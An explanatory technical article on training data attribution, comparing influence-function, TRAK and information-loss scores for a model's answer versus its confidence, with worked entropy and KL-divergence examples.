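# Crediting training data for a model's answer or for its confidence

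## What training data attribution measures

Training data attribution assigns credit for a machine learning model's behaviour to the examples in its training data. A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets them so that the model makes small errors on a large collection of examples. An attribution method takes something the trained model does and scores each training example for its part in producing it. Researchers use these scores to explain predictions, debug models and find mislabelled or poisoned data, among other applications listed in *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023).

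Attribution scores depend on which feature of the model's behaviour they are meant to explain. Suppose a user asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.97, Canberra (the right answer) 0.02, and everything else 0.01. Travel pages that treat Sydney as the country's chief city are a likely cause of the answer. The same pages may also have made the model so certain, but so may thousands of quiz questions, none of them about Australia, each followed by a single unqualified answer. A search for the source of the answer could rank the quiz questions low, while a search for the source of the certainty ranks them high.

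The question about Australia is the query, which is the input whose result we want to explain, optionally paired with a given output. The attribution target is a number computed from the model, and attribution credits changes in that number to training examples. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calls this target the measurement function. An answer target measures which output the model favours and how strongly, while a confidence target measures how uncertain the model is, whichever output it favours.

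### The removal counterfactual

Most attribution methods try to estimate what the model would have done if its developers had retrained it without certain examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this removal counterfactual into deep learning. Write $\phi(\theta)$ for the target, $\theta^*$ for the trained parameters and $\theta^*_{-z}$ for the parameters after retraining without example $z$. The effect of removal is then

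$$\phi(\theta^*_{-z}) - \phi(\theta^*).$$

A travel page supported the answer "Sydney" if deleting the page lowers that answer's log-probability, and a batch of quiz pages supported the model's certainty if deleting the batch makes the model less certain. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) defines attribution for any target that varies smoothly with the model's parameters. However, the paper and most earlier work use only the loss on the query, a penalty that grows as the model gives a specified output less probability.

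Computing this difference exactly requires retraining the model once per example. Koh and Liang worked with 55,000 images of handwritten digits, which would mean 55,000 training runs. Sindlinger and colleagues scored samples of five million sentences. Datamodels, a method that needs less computation, trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a linear regression that predicts the target from which examples were included. Park and colleagues report that even this can take tens or hundreds of thousands of models.

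### The influence function

An influence function estimates, to first order and without retraining, how the target changes when one training example gets slightly more or less weight. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) derives it in three steps for any quantity measured on the query.

Start by reweighting. Training finds the parameters that minimise the average loss $L$ over $n$ examples. Give one example $z$ an extra weight $\varepsilon$:

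$$\theta^*(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon\, L(z,\theta).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the original model, and at $\varepsilon = -1/n$ the example is gone.

Next, find how far the parameters move. A gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that gives how fast a number changes as each parameter changes. At a minimum every slope of the training loss is zero. The slopes must be zero at the new minimum too, so the pull of the extra weight has to balance the pull of the rest of the data. Differentiating that balance with respect to $\varepsilon$ gives

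$$\left.\frac{d\theta^*(\varepsilon)}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures curvature. The parameters shift much less in steeply curved directions, where a small move greatly increases the loss on the other examples, than in flat ones. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points.

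Last, convert the parameter shift into a change in the target by multiplying by the target's own gradient:

$$\mathcal{I}_\phi(z) = -\nabla_\theta \phi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*).$$

Multiplying this score by $-1/n$ gives the estimate of the removal counterfactual.

The target appears in the formula once, as $\nabla_\theta\phi$. Switching from an answer target to a confidence target changes that gradient but not the Hessian or the gradients of the training examples, so two targets can rank the training data differently only if their gradients point in different directions. The switch also takes little compute. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, multiply the target's gradient by the inverse Hessian once and then take a simple product with each training gradient, so a second target on the same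 query takes about as much compute as a second query.

When the target is the loss, a positive score means that extra weight on the example raises the loss, so the example is harmful (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*). A positive score may be a good thing when the target is entropy, because it means that the example makes the model less certain. Sindlinger and colleagues score the removal of an example instead of added weight, which reverses every sign.

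### Assumptions and repairs

The derivation requires that training has reached a true minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, since otherwise $H$ may have no inverse. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, can meet both conditions. Koh and Liang took a digit that such a classifier had misclassified, removed the 500 training images with the largest scores one at a time, and retrained after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

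Neural networks usually violate both conditions, because developers stop training before it converges and the loss is flat or curves downwards in many directions. The standard fix is to replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$, an approximation that treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters and never has downward curvature. Researchers then add damping, a small positive number $\lambda$, to the curvature in every direction, which guarantees that $G + \lambda I$ has an inverse. In a model with one parameter and a curvature of 0.001, an example with gradient 0.2 would shift the parameter by 200 per unit of weight without damping, but only by about 2 with damping of 0.1. If the curvature were 4, the same damping would barely change the shift.

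This repair changes what the score estimates. Grosse and colleagues explain that the damped formula describes a different training problem, in which the weight on one example changes while the parameters and the outputs on the training data must stay close to their earlier values. The score therefore estimates the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model. Retraining from scratch could produce a different model, and Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits during training. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues later recovered influence functions without assuming convexity. In practice, the estimates can still correspond only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering data in language models, according to several studies cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*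 (2026).

Size is a separate obstacle. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, and the best-known methods differ mainly in how they avoid it:

- EK-FAC influence, which Grosse and colleagues applied to models of up to 52 billion parameters, approximates $G$ layer by layer from much smaller matrices.
- TRAK treats a trained network as linear in its parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection and averages over a handful of trained models.
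- TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, uses no Hessian and adds up products of training and query gradients over checkpoints saved during training.

TracIn scores account for the fall in query loss during training, not the effect of deleting an example. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage when the data contain near-copies, because deleting one copy may change nothing even though the copies together matter a great deal. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *DAUNCE* that TRAK has the same general form as an influence function but uses the margin in place of the loss. TRAK also builds its matrix from margin gradients, so changing its target can involve more than replacing one gradient.

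### Answer targets and confidence targets

Park and colleagues leave the choice of target to the setting. The usual candidates, with their values for the Australian query, are these.

| Target | Kind | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Answer | $\ln p$ of a given output | −0.03 for Sydney |
| Loss | Answer | $-\ln p$ of a given output, often the correct one | 3.91 for Canberra |
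| Margin | Answer | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of one output against all others | 3.48 for Sydney |
| Entropy | Confidence | $-\sum p \ln p$ over all outputs, in nats (natural-logarithm units) | 0.15, counting "everything else" as one output |
| Posterior variance | Confidence | spread of the prediction over models that fit the data | needs a distribution over models |
| Stated confidence | Confidence | the certainty the model expresses in words | for instance "95% sure" |

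For one output and one query, an influence function ranks training examples the same way under all three answer targets, apart from sign. This is because the gradient of the loss is that of the log-probability with its sign reversed, and the gradient of the margin is that of the log-probability divided by $1-p$. The rankings can differ when an auditor adds up scores over many queries. At $p = 0.97$ the margin multiplies a query's scores by 33 relative to the log-probability, so confident answers dominate the total. The choice of output matters more than the choice among the three targets, because the gradients for different outputs, such as the loss on Canberra and the log-probability of Sydney, are generally not parallel.

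Entropy would be the same 0.15 nats if the model gave Canberra 0.97 and Sydney 0.02. *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (2021) attributes entropy to features of the input image rather than to training examples. It also notes that entropy can mix epistemic uncertainty, which more training data could remove, with uncertainty from noise in the data. Separating the two requires a posterior, a probability distribution over models given the training data. A single trained network makes a single prediction, so there is no spread to measure unless someone constructs a posterior around the network. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) construct one in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* to score data by information loss, the rise in entropy at a query when a set of examples is left out of training.

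A model states its confidence in text, but the influence formula requires a number that varies smoothly with the model's parameters. One workable substitute is the log-probability of the words that express the confidence. This is the same kind of target used for answers, applied to a statement about certainty.

The word "confidence" can reasonably be used for the probability of one label, which blurs the distinction between crediting data for an answer and crediting it for confidence. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) computes scores from the loss on the label the model predicts, and describes a positive score as meaning that removing the example would lower the model's confidence. These scores still credit examples for the answer, and they may rank examples differently from scores based on entropy.

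### Three roles of uncertainty

Attribution research uses uncertainty for three purposes, and the word "uncertainty" in a paper's title may refer to any of them. One purpose is to explain the uncertainty itself, with entropy or posterior variance as the attribution target.

Uncertainty can also be a tool for estimating influence on something else. Pan and colleagues train a set of slightly perturbed copies of a model and measure how the loss on a training example and the loss on the query vary together across the copies. The copies drift further in flat directions than in steep ones, so their covariance provides the information that the inverse Hessian would have supplied. Although the method's full name is "Data Attribution through Uncertainty Estimation", its target is the loss, and a high score does not mean that an example made the model certain. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free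 Data Attribution* (2025) similarly samples parameters near the trained ones and takes the covariance between the training loss and a chosen target. That target could be either the model's answer or its confidence, because the sampling does not determine which one is measured.

Finally, the attribution score may be noisy. Training involves random starting values and a random order of examples, so the same data can produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom split the error of a removal prediction into a part that a better method could reduce and a part that comes from this randomness, which no method can credit to data. They then fixed the random choices, so that only the data could vary, and computed the influence function exactly by differentiating through all of training. When they dropped random 1% subsets from the training set of an image classifier, the rank correlation between predicted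 and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. Noise in the score does not measure the model's uncertainty. The model can give "Sydney" a high probability after every training run, even if the credit for any one travel page changes from run to run.

### What an auditor wants from the scores

An auditor may want to find the data responsible for a behaviour, predict what removing it would do, or explain the behaviour to other people. A set of scores can be adequate for one of these purposes but not another. A ranking is enough for finding data, because someone will read the top of the list and judge it, and a few irrelevant pages there waste only reading time.

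Predicting the result of retraining is a more demanding goal, which Park and colleagues test with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain the model on random subsets of the data, predict the target for each subset by summing the scores of the examples in it, and compute the rank correlation between predictions and results. Summing the scores ignores interactions between examples, and Tailor and colleagues point out that it counts near-duplicates repeatedly. Even a perfect correlation shows only that the predictions are in the right order, so an auditor who has to say how far the probability of Sydney would fall also needs scores on the correct scale.

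Explanation depends on what the influential examples have in common. Grosse and colleagues hope that reading them can help settle questions that a model's outputs alone leave open, such as whether a false statement is spliced together from training passages or comes from a more general pattern. But *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports a claim they already want to make. Someone could also choose the target this way. For example, a developer who would rather not discuss the travel pages could report only the entropy scores, which may point to the quiz questions. Fixing the target before computing any scores guards against this.

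## Small calculations in which the two targets agree and differ

For a model with two or three possible answers, a few lines of algebra show when the gradients of an answer target and a confidence target point in different directions, so that the two targets can rank the training data differently. The three calculations below and the numerical examples around them follow from the definitions and do not come from a published paper. The first two calculations use the margin as the answer target, as research on classifiers usually does.

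### Why researchers choose the margin over the loss

Park and colleagues call the loss a natural choice of target, yet for classifiers their method, TRAK, uses the margin of the correct label. Their reason is algebraic. If the correct label has probability $p$ and margin $f$, then $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, so the usual training loss for classifiers becomes

$$-\ln p = \ln\left(1+e^{-f}\right).$$

This is the loss of a two-class logistic regression. If the margin is roughly linear in the parameters near their trained values, the network behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are the margin gradients. A formula from the early 1980s gives a good estimate of how a logistic regression changes when one example is removed. A linear approximation of the loss itself would not help, because a straight line has no minimum, so there would be no retrained model to solve for.

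The margin also reduces the number of problems to solve. One alternative, treating each pair of classes as a separate two-class problem, would create about a million problems for the 1,000 classes of the image collection ImageNet. TRAK needs only one because the correct label is always available.

The loss still matters on the training side. Its slope with respect to the margin is $-(1-p)$, so TRAK weights each training example by $1-p$. An example that the model fits with probability 0.99 gets a weight of 0.01, while one fitted with probability 0.5 gets 0.5. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical study of the method's errors, also separates a smooth model output from a loss that is a function of that output. This setup covers squared and Poisson losses as well as the classifier loss.

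For language models, *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) treats the prediction of each token as a classification task and averages the margins. Tokens that the model predicts with near certainty therefore count for more than they would in an average loss, just as confident answers do in a total over many queries. The printed algorithm omits the logarithm from the margin, which matters to anyone implementing the method.

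For a single query, estimates based on the margin and the loss give the same ranking but can differ greatly in the size of the effect they predict. Suppose removing a batch of travel pages lowers the margin of "Sydney" by 4, from 3.48 to −0.52. The loss on "Sydney" rises from 0.03 to 0.99, but a first-order estimate of the loss predicts a rise to only 0.15 because the slope is shallow at the starting point. Estimating the margin first and then converting it to a loss avoids this error if the margin is close to linear over that range.

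Later papers have mostly kept this choice. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, test classifiers on the correct-class margin "in line with past works" and give no other reason. Their more accurate treatment of the inverse Hessian produced scores whose rank correlation with actual retraining was around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several trained models. For classifiers, those figures measure how well the method predicts margins. Whether they also indicate how well it predicts entropy depends on how many answers the model can give.

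### Two possible answers

Suppose a model can give only two answers, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and let $m$ be the margin of the first. The entropy is

$$H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

Differentiating with respect to $p$ gives $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which is $-m$. The probability in turn changes with the margin at the rate $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two,

$$\frac{dH}{dm} = -m\,p(1-p).$$

The gradient of the entropy is therefore the gradient of the margin times a number, and the influence function has the same property:

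$$\mathcal{I}_H(z) = -m\,p(1-p)\;\mathcal{I}_m(z).$$

The multiplier depends on the query but not on the training example $z$. If $m$ is the margin of the favoured answer, every example that strengthens the answer lowers the entropy in proportion, so the two targets rank the examples in opposite orders. This holds with damping and approximations to the Hessian, as long as both scores use the same ones. It also holds for every comparison by a Bradley-Terry reward model, which gives the probability that one of two responses is better.

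The multiplier varies a great deal from query to query.

| $p$ | Margin $m$ | Multiplier $-m\,p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | −0.050 |
| 0.82 | 1.52 | −0.224 |
| 0.97 | 3.48 | −0.101 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | −0.007 |

At $p = 0.5$ every training example has an entropy score of zero, because entropy peaks there at $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, and a small change in the margin in either direction barely affects it. An example that raises the margin by 0.2 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the entropy by only 0.005 nats. An auditor who searched by entropy would therefore find nothing, even though the answer is easiest to flip at this point and a single example can decide it.

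First-order entropy scores can also be badly wrong for large removals. Suppose a query has $m = 1$ and an entropy of 0.582 nats, and removing a batch of data lowers the margin by 2. The new margin is −1, so the other answer is now more likely, but by symmetry the entropy is still 0.582 nats. The influence function predicts 0.975 nats, which is more than the maximum entropy for two answers.

Even with only two answers per query, the rankings can differ when an auditor adds up scores over many queries. Suppose a travel page raises the margin by 0.01 at a query where $p = 0.82$, a quiz page raises it by 0.05 at another where $p = 0.999$, and neither page affects the other query. The quiz page ranks higher by total margin, 0.05 to 0.01, but the travel page ranks higher by total entropy because it lowers entropy by 0.0022 nats, compared with 0.0003 for the quiz page.

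Entropy scores can even cancel when summed over queries. TRAK uses the correct label's margin, which is negative wherever the model is wrong, and at those queries a push towards the right answer raises the entropy. A training example that raises the correct margin by 0.01 at one query with $m = 1.52$ and at another with $m = -1.52$ has a total margin score of 0.02 and a total entropy score of zero. A dataset-wide audit of confidence would miss this example even though it helped at both queries.

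### Three possible answers

With a third answer the targets can disagree at a single query. The entropy then has two parts,

$$H = h(p) + (1-p)\,H_{\text{rest}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the favoured answer, $h(p)$ is the two-way entropy of that answer against everything else, and $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy among the remaining answers once the favoured one is out of the running. The margin determines $h(p)$ and the weight $1-p$. It contains no information about $H_{\text{rest}}$.

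Suppose an earlier version of the model from the Australian example gives Sydney a probability of 0.5, Canberra 0.3 and Melbourne 0.2. Suppose also that further training on a page about the federal parliament's 1927 move from Melbourne to Canberra leaves Sydney's logit unchanged, raises Canberra's by 0.3 and lowers Melbourne's by 0.3. Multiplying each old probability by $e$ raised to its logit's shift gives 0.500, 0.405 and 0.148, and dividing these by their sum, 1.053, gives the new probabilities.

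| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the page | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 1.030 |
| After the page | 0.475 | 0.385 | 0.141 | 0.997 |

The model is now more certain overall, but it gives its answer a lower probability. Nearly all of the fall in entropy comes from the split between Canberra and Melbourne, whose contribution drops from 0.337 to 0.305 nats. The contribution from the split between Sydney and the other cities barely changes, from 0.693 to 0.692 nats.

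The page therefore counts as evidence against the answer in a search for the source of "Sydney", but as a cause in a search for the source of the model's confidence. An auditor trying to reduce overconfidence might delete a page that was moving the model towards the truth. The opposite shift, with Canberra down by 0.3 and Melbourne up by 0.3, raises both Sydney's probability, to 0.504, and the entropy, to 1.035 nats.

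Such disagreements need a particular kind of training example. With respect to the three logits, the log-probability of Sydney has the gradient (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) and the entropy has the gradient (−0.168, 0.052, 0.116). These gradients are about 19 degrees short of exactly opposite, so if training examples shifted the logits in random directions, only about one small shift in ten would move Sydney's probability and the entropy the same way. At the original query, where the probabilities were 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the figure is about one in seventy. Real examples do not shift logits at random, so neither figure predicts how often the targets will disagree in practice. With three answers, though, a much larger share of the possible small shifts makes the targets disagree when the model is undecided.

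A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so the two targets can differ even when the model is confident in its answer. With $p = 0.97$, the two-way part of the entropy, $h(p)$, is 0.135 nats. Spreading the remaining 0.03 evenly over 50,000 tokens would add another term, $(1-p)H_{\text{rest}}$, of about 0.32 nats, so most of the entropy would come from outputs that the model almost never gives. An auditor can check for this by computing the two terms as separate targets.

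### One observation and a Gaussian belief

Entropy can also measure the uncertainty of a belief about an unknown quantity, where data may remove some of it. There are two common ways to score what one observation did to a belief. One is the fall in entropy. The other is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the old belief to the new one,

$$K = \int \text{new}(\theta)\,\ln\frac{\text{new}(\theta)}{\text{old}(\theta)}\,d\theta,$$

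which is zero when the two beliefs are identical and grows as the new one moves away from the old.

Let the old belief about $\theta$ be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the observation be $y = \theta + \text{noise}$, with a noise variance of 1. The belief and the observation are equally precise, so the new mean lies halfway between them at $y/2$, and the new variance is 1/2. The entropy of a Gaussian is $\frac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. Halving the variance lowers it by $\frac12\ln 2$, or 0.347 nats, whatever the value of $y$. For the divergence, the formula for two Gaussians in *Fast Bayesian experimental design* (2017) gives

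$$K = \tfrac12\ln 2 - \tfrac14 + \tfrac{y^2}{8}.$$

| Observation $y$ | New mean | Fall in entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.097 |
| 1 or −1 | 0.5 or −0.5 | 0.347 | 0.222 |
| 3 or −3 | 1.5 or −1.5 | 0.347 | 1.222 |
| Average over $y$ | | 0.347 | 0.347 |

The last row follows because $y$ has a variance of 2 under the old belief, so $y^2/8$ averages 1/4 and cancels the $-\frac14$. The shared average is the mutual information between the observation and the unknown quantity, which is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other.

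If $y$ is a training label, KL divergence can expose an error that entropy reduction misses. A badly wrong label of 3 scores more than five times as high by KL divergence as an ordinary label of 1. Both labels lower the entropy equally, because the reduction depends on the measurement's precision and not on its value. The same is true of entropy in Gaussian-process regression, a related model that some attribution methods build on. An auditor looking for mislabelled data would therefore use KL divergence, while one looking for the measurements that narrowed the belief would use entropy reduction.

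The amount of information also depends on whether the belief is about the parameter or a new outcome. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, prove that when observations are independent given the parameter, data carry on average no more information about a new outcome than about the parameter. In the Gaussian example, one observation lowers the entropy of $\theta$ by 0.347 nats but that of the next observation by only 0.144, because the next observation has its own noise. Attribution usually concerns a model's output at a query, so information about parameters can overstate what the data contributed to that output.

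### Two ways to score a single observation

The theory behind these scores began with experimental design. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) used Claude Shannon's theory of communication to measure how much an experiment would teach when the aim is to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) explains that Lindley took the negative of entropy as the amount of information in a belief, and scored an experiment by the difference in information between the beliefs before and after it. Averaged over possible results, this difference is the mutual information. Experimenters still choose designs that maximise it, according to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026).

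A designer can work with the average because there are no results yet. In attribution the data are already fixed and the question is what these particular examples did, so the equality of the averages does not help, and the scorer has to pick one of the two measures. *Information Theory and Statistics* makes a similar point about Bayesian analysis, where the statistician knows the actual entropy, not its expectation, after the observations arrive.

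Neuroscientists met the same problem when they asked how much a single response of a neuron reveals about a stimulus. DeWeese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, showed that the definition then in common use has a serious flaw, because it is not additive over successive observations. They proposed an alternative and proved that it is the only additive definition. Bezzi, in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, identifies this alternative as the fall in entropy, and also credits DeWeese and Meister with a proof that the KL divergence is the only way to divide mutual information among single observations that never gives a negative score.

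The Gaussian belief shows that entropy reductions are additive and KL divergences are not. Suppose that after the observation $y = 3$, a second one arrives with $y = -3$. The mean returns to 0 and the variance falls to 1/3. The entropy falls by 0.347 nats at the first step and 0.203 at the second. The sum, 0.549 after rounding, is exactly the fall from the original belief to the final one. The KL divergences of the two steps are 1.222 and 2.286, which sum to 3.508, but the divergence from the original belief to the final one is only 0.216 because the second observation undid most of the first one's effect. Adding the divergences would therefore credit the two observations with about sixteen times their joint effect.

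The scores add up to the total reduction in entropy only if each observation is scored given the earlier ones. The later observation then lowers the entropy by less, even though the two are equally precise. If an auditor instead removes each one separately from the complete pair, as a removal counterfactual does, both score 0.203 nats. These scores sum to 0.405, well short of the total of 0.549, because each observation partly makes up for the loss of the other. Additive scores therefore depend on the order of the data, and leave-one-out scores do not add up to the total even for entropy.

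The entropy score's drawback is that it can be negative. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) points out that data lower entropy on average but not in every case. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Australia's capital is Sydney, gives Canberra the other 10%, and then reads something that makes the two equally likely. Entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats, so the reading scores −0.368, although it corrected an unjustified certainty. The KL divergence for the same reading is 0.511 nats.

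Bezzi gives an example in which the two scores rank the same item at opposite extremes. A rat runs along a track with six positions, and one of its neurons fires at about 20 spikes per second in one position and is silent in the others. Each score measures how much a position reveals about the firing rate. If the rate varies enough from visit to visit, it is less predictable in the active position than over the track as a whole, and the entropy score ranks that position as the least informative of the six. KL divergence ranks it as by far the most informative, which matches the usual view that the neuron signals that place.

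For continuous quantities, the entropy score also depends on the scale of measurement. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that linear changes of scale do not affect the fall in entropy, whereas the KL divergence stays the same under any one-to-one change. If $\theta$ in the Gaussian example is the logarithm of a price, observing $y = 1$ lowers the entropy of the log-price by 0.347 nats but raises the entropy of the price by 0.153 nats. The KL divergence is 0.222 nats either way. Entropy over a fixed list of answers, such as the three cities, does not have this problem.

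Neither score is widely accepted. *Coordinate invariance*, a later paper on neural coding, notes that measures for single stimuli or responses generally give incompatible values, and that researchers still argue for one measure over another.

Neither score shows which way the mean moved. Observations of 3 and −3 produce the same fall in entropy and the same KL divergence, although one moves the mean to 1.5 and the other to −1.5. As Ebrahimi and colleagues point out, the divergence also doesn't show which of the two beliefs it compares is more informative. The sign of an entropy score shows whether the belief became more or less certain, but an auditor needs a signed target, such as the mean or the margin, to learn which answer the data favoured.

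## Scoring image classifier data by the information lost

Measuring a Gaussian quantity once lowers the entropy of a belief about it by the same amount, whatever value the measurement gives. Tailor and colleagues extend this calculation to neural networks. They score a set of training examples by how much more uncertain the model would be about a query without them, and test the scores on two image classifiers and one text classifier.

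Let $f_*$ be the model's output at the query, $D$ the training data and $S$ a set of examples from it. The information loss is the rise in entropy when $S$ is missing:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{loss}}(S) = H[f_* \mid D \setminus S] - H[f_* \mid D].$$

Information gain starts from no data at all and measures the fall in entropy when only $S$ arrives:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{gain}}(S) = H[f_*] - H[f_* \mid S].$$

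Information loss captures what the rest of the data cannot replace. Information gain captures what the set would supply on its own.

$f_*$ is a single number, in most of the experiments the logit of the query's correct class, and its entropy describes how widely it varies across models that fit the data. This differs from the entropy of the class probabilities. Suppose a classifier trains on thousands of blurred photographs, half of them labelled "cat" and half "dog". On a new blurred photograph, it may give each label a probability of 0.5, which is the highest possible entropy for two classes, even though the logits are almost certain given the data. Information loss therefore concerns only epistemic uncertainty.

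### A Gaussian process built from gradients

Since a single trained network gives only one value of $f_*$, Tailor and colleagues replace it with a surrogate that gives a spread of values. They treat the network as linear in its parameters near the trained values and place a Gaussian belief on how far the parameters might lie from those values. The outputs at any list of inputs then follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which makes the surrogate a Gaussian process. The covariance between two outputs is the inner product of their gradients:

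$$k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\,\nabla_\theta f(x')^\top.$$

Two images are similar in this sense if a change of parameters that raises the output on one also raises it on the other.

The surrogate treats each training label as a measurement of the output with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For classification this means turning class labels into numbers and fitting them by regression. After training on $D$, the variance of the output at the query is

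$$v_*(D) = k_{**} - \mathbf{k}_{D*}^\top\left(\mathbf{K}_D + \sigma^2 \mathbf{I}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_{D*},$$

where $k_{**}$ is the variance before any data, $\mathbf{k}_{D*}$ lists the similarities between the query and the training examples, and $\mathbf{K}_D$ holds the similarities among the training examples. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, so both scores reduce to logarithms of variance ratios:

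$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{loss}}(S) = \tfrac12\ln\frac{v_*(D\setminus S)}{v_*(D)}, \qquad \mathcal{I}_{\text{gain}}(S) = \tfrac12\ln\frac{k_{**}}{v_*(S)}.$$

### No labels and no sign

These formulas don't use the training labels. If someone changed the label on a photograph of an aeroplane to "bird" and kept the surrogate fixed, every score would stay the same. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) describes this as a special case that holds for Gaussian-process regression with Gaussian noise.

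Labels do affect the scores indirectly. Training labels shape the model's parameters, so retraining on the changed label would alter the gradients and therefore the similarities. The query's label determines which logit becomes $f_*$.

Tailor and colleagues want this independence. An influence function gives mislabelled examples large scores because the model fits them badly and their loss gradients are large. Information loss is meant to credit examples for resolving uncertainty, not for label noise.

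The same property makes the score less useful to an auditor. The score cannot detect wrong labels, so it cannot find label flips in preference data or distinguish a travel page that names Sydney as Australia's capital from an atlas entry that names Canberra, if the two have similar gradients. It cannot detect contradictory labels either. Two copies of one photograph, labelled "aeroplane" and "bird", reduce the surrogate's variance exactly as much as two copies with the same label, although a real classifier trained on the contradictory pair would tend to divide its probability between the classes.

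Information loss is also never negative, because removing data can never lower the variance in the surrogate. The score therefore cannot identify examples that made the model less certain, and a high score doesn't show whether an example pushed the logit up or down.

### A criterion from active learning

The idea of scoring data without labels comes from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay (1992) derived three criteria, each for gaining information about a different kind of quantity. One, which MacKay called mean marginal information gain, averages the information gained about outputs at chosen inputs. According to *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), it is the original form of what researchers now call expected predictive information gain.

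The usual alternative is to seek information about the model's parameters. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can fail badly. In its example, a Gaussian process has to predict a function at inputs between 0 and 1, but the measurements are taken at $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. As $M$ grows, the information the measurements provide about the whole function grows without limit, but they provide almost none about the predictions. In the paper's experiments with real models, selection by parameter information also did worse as the pool of candidates grew, because larger pools contain more obscure inputs. Information loss avoids this problem because it measures uncertainty at the query.

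But an active learner must score candidates without labels because nobody has labelled them yet. In attribution the labels already exist, so a score that leaves them out discards evidence the auditor has.

The calculation can include labels. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies predictive information gain to pretrained models that classify rows of a table after reading labelled rows as input. The method adds the candidate row with each possible label in turn, records how the prediction changes, and averages over the labels. The gain is zero exactly when no possible label would change the prediction at the target. An attribution method could instead use only the example's actual label. The score would then depend on that label, and it could be negative if the example made the model less certain.

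MacKay warned that all three criteria assume the true explanation is among the hypotheses being considered, and called this perhaps their main weakness. For information loss, this means assuming that the linear approximation holds, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the noise level is the same for every example.

### What RelatIF removes

Tailor and colleagues compare their score with *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020), an earlier attempt to keep outliers out of explanations. Barshan and colleagues found that influence functions return the same few badly fitted examples for many different queries. They took the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. These lists contained only 4,869 distinct images, and the model gave their labels an average probability of 0.511.

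RelatIF divides each training example's influence score by a measure of that example's overall effect on the model. One version divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself, which turns the score into a kind of cosine similarity. The lists then contained 26,430 distinct images with an average probability of 0.928.

In Appendix D of their paper, Tailor and colleagues argue that RelatIF does not depend on the training label either. Take a model with one output and squared loss, and write $e = f - y$ for the residual, the gap between output and label. The loss gradient is the residual times the output's gradient, which we can write as $e\,\phi$. The cosine between query and training example is then

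$$\frac{e_*\,e_z\;\phi_*^\top H^{-1}\phi_x}{\sqrt{e_*^2\;\phi_*^\top H^{-1}\phi_*}\;\sqrt{e_z^2\;\phi_x^\top H^{-1}\phi_x}}.$$

The appendix cancels the residuals above and below the line. However, the square root of a squared residual is its absolute value, so the cancellation leaves a sign behind:

$$\text{RelatIF} = \operatorname{sign}(e_*\,e_z)\;\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\phi_*^\top H^{-1}\phi_x}{\sqrt{\phi_*^\top H^{-1}\phi_*}\;\sqrt{\phi_x^\top H^{-1}\phi_x}}.$$

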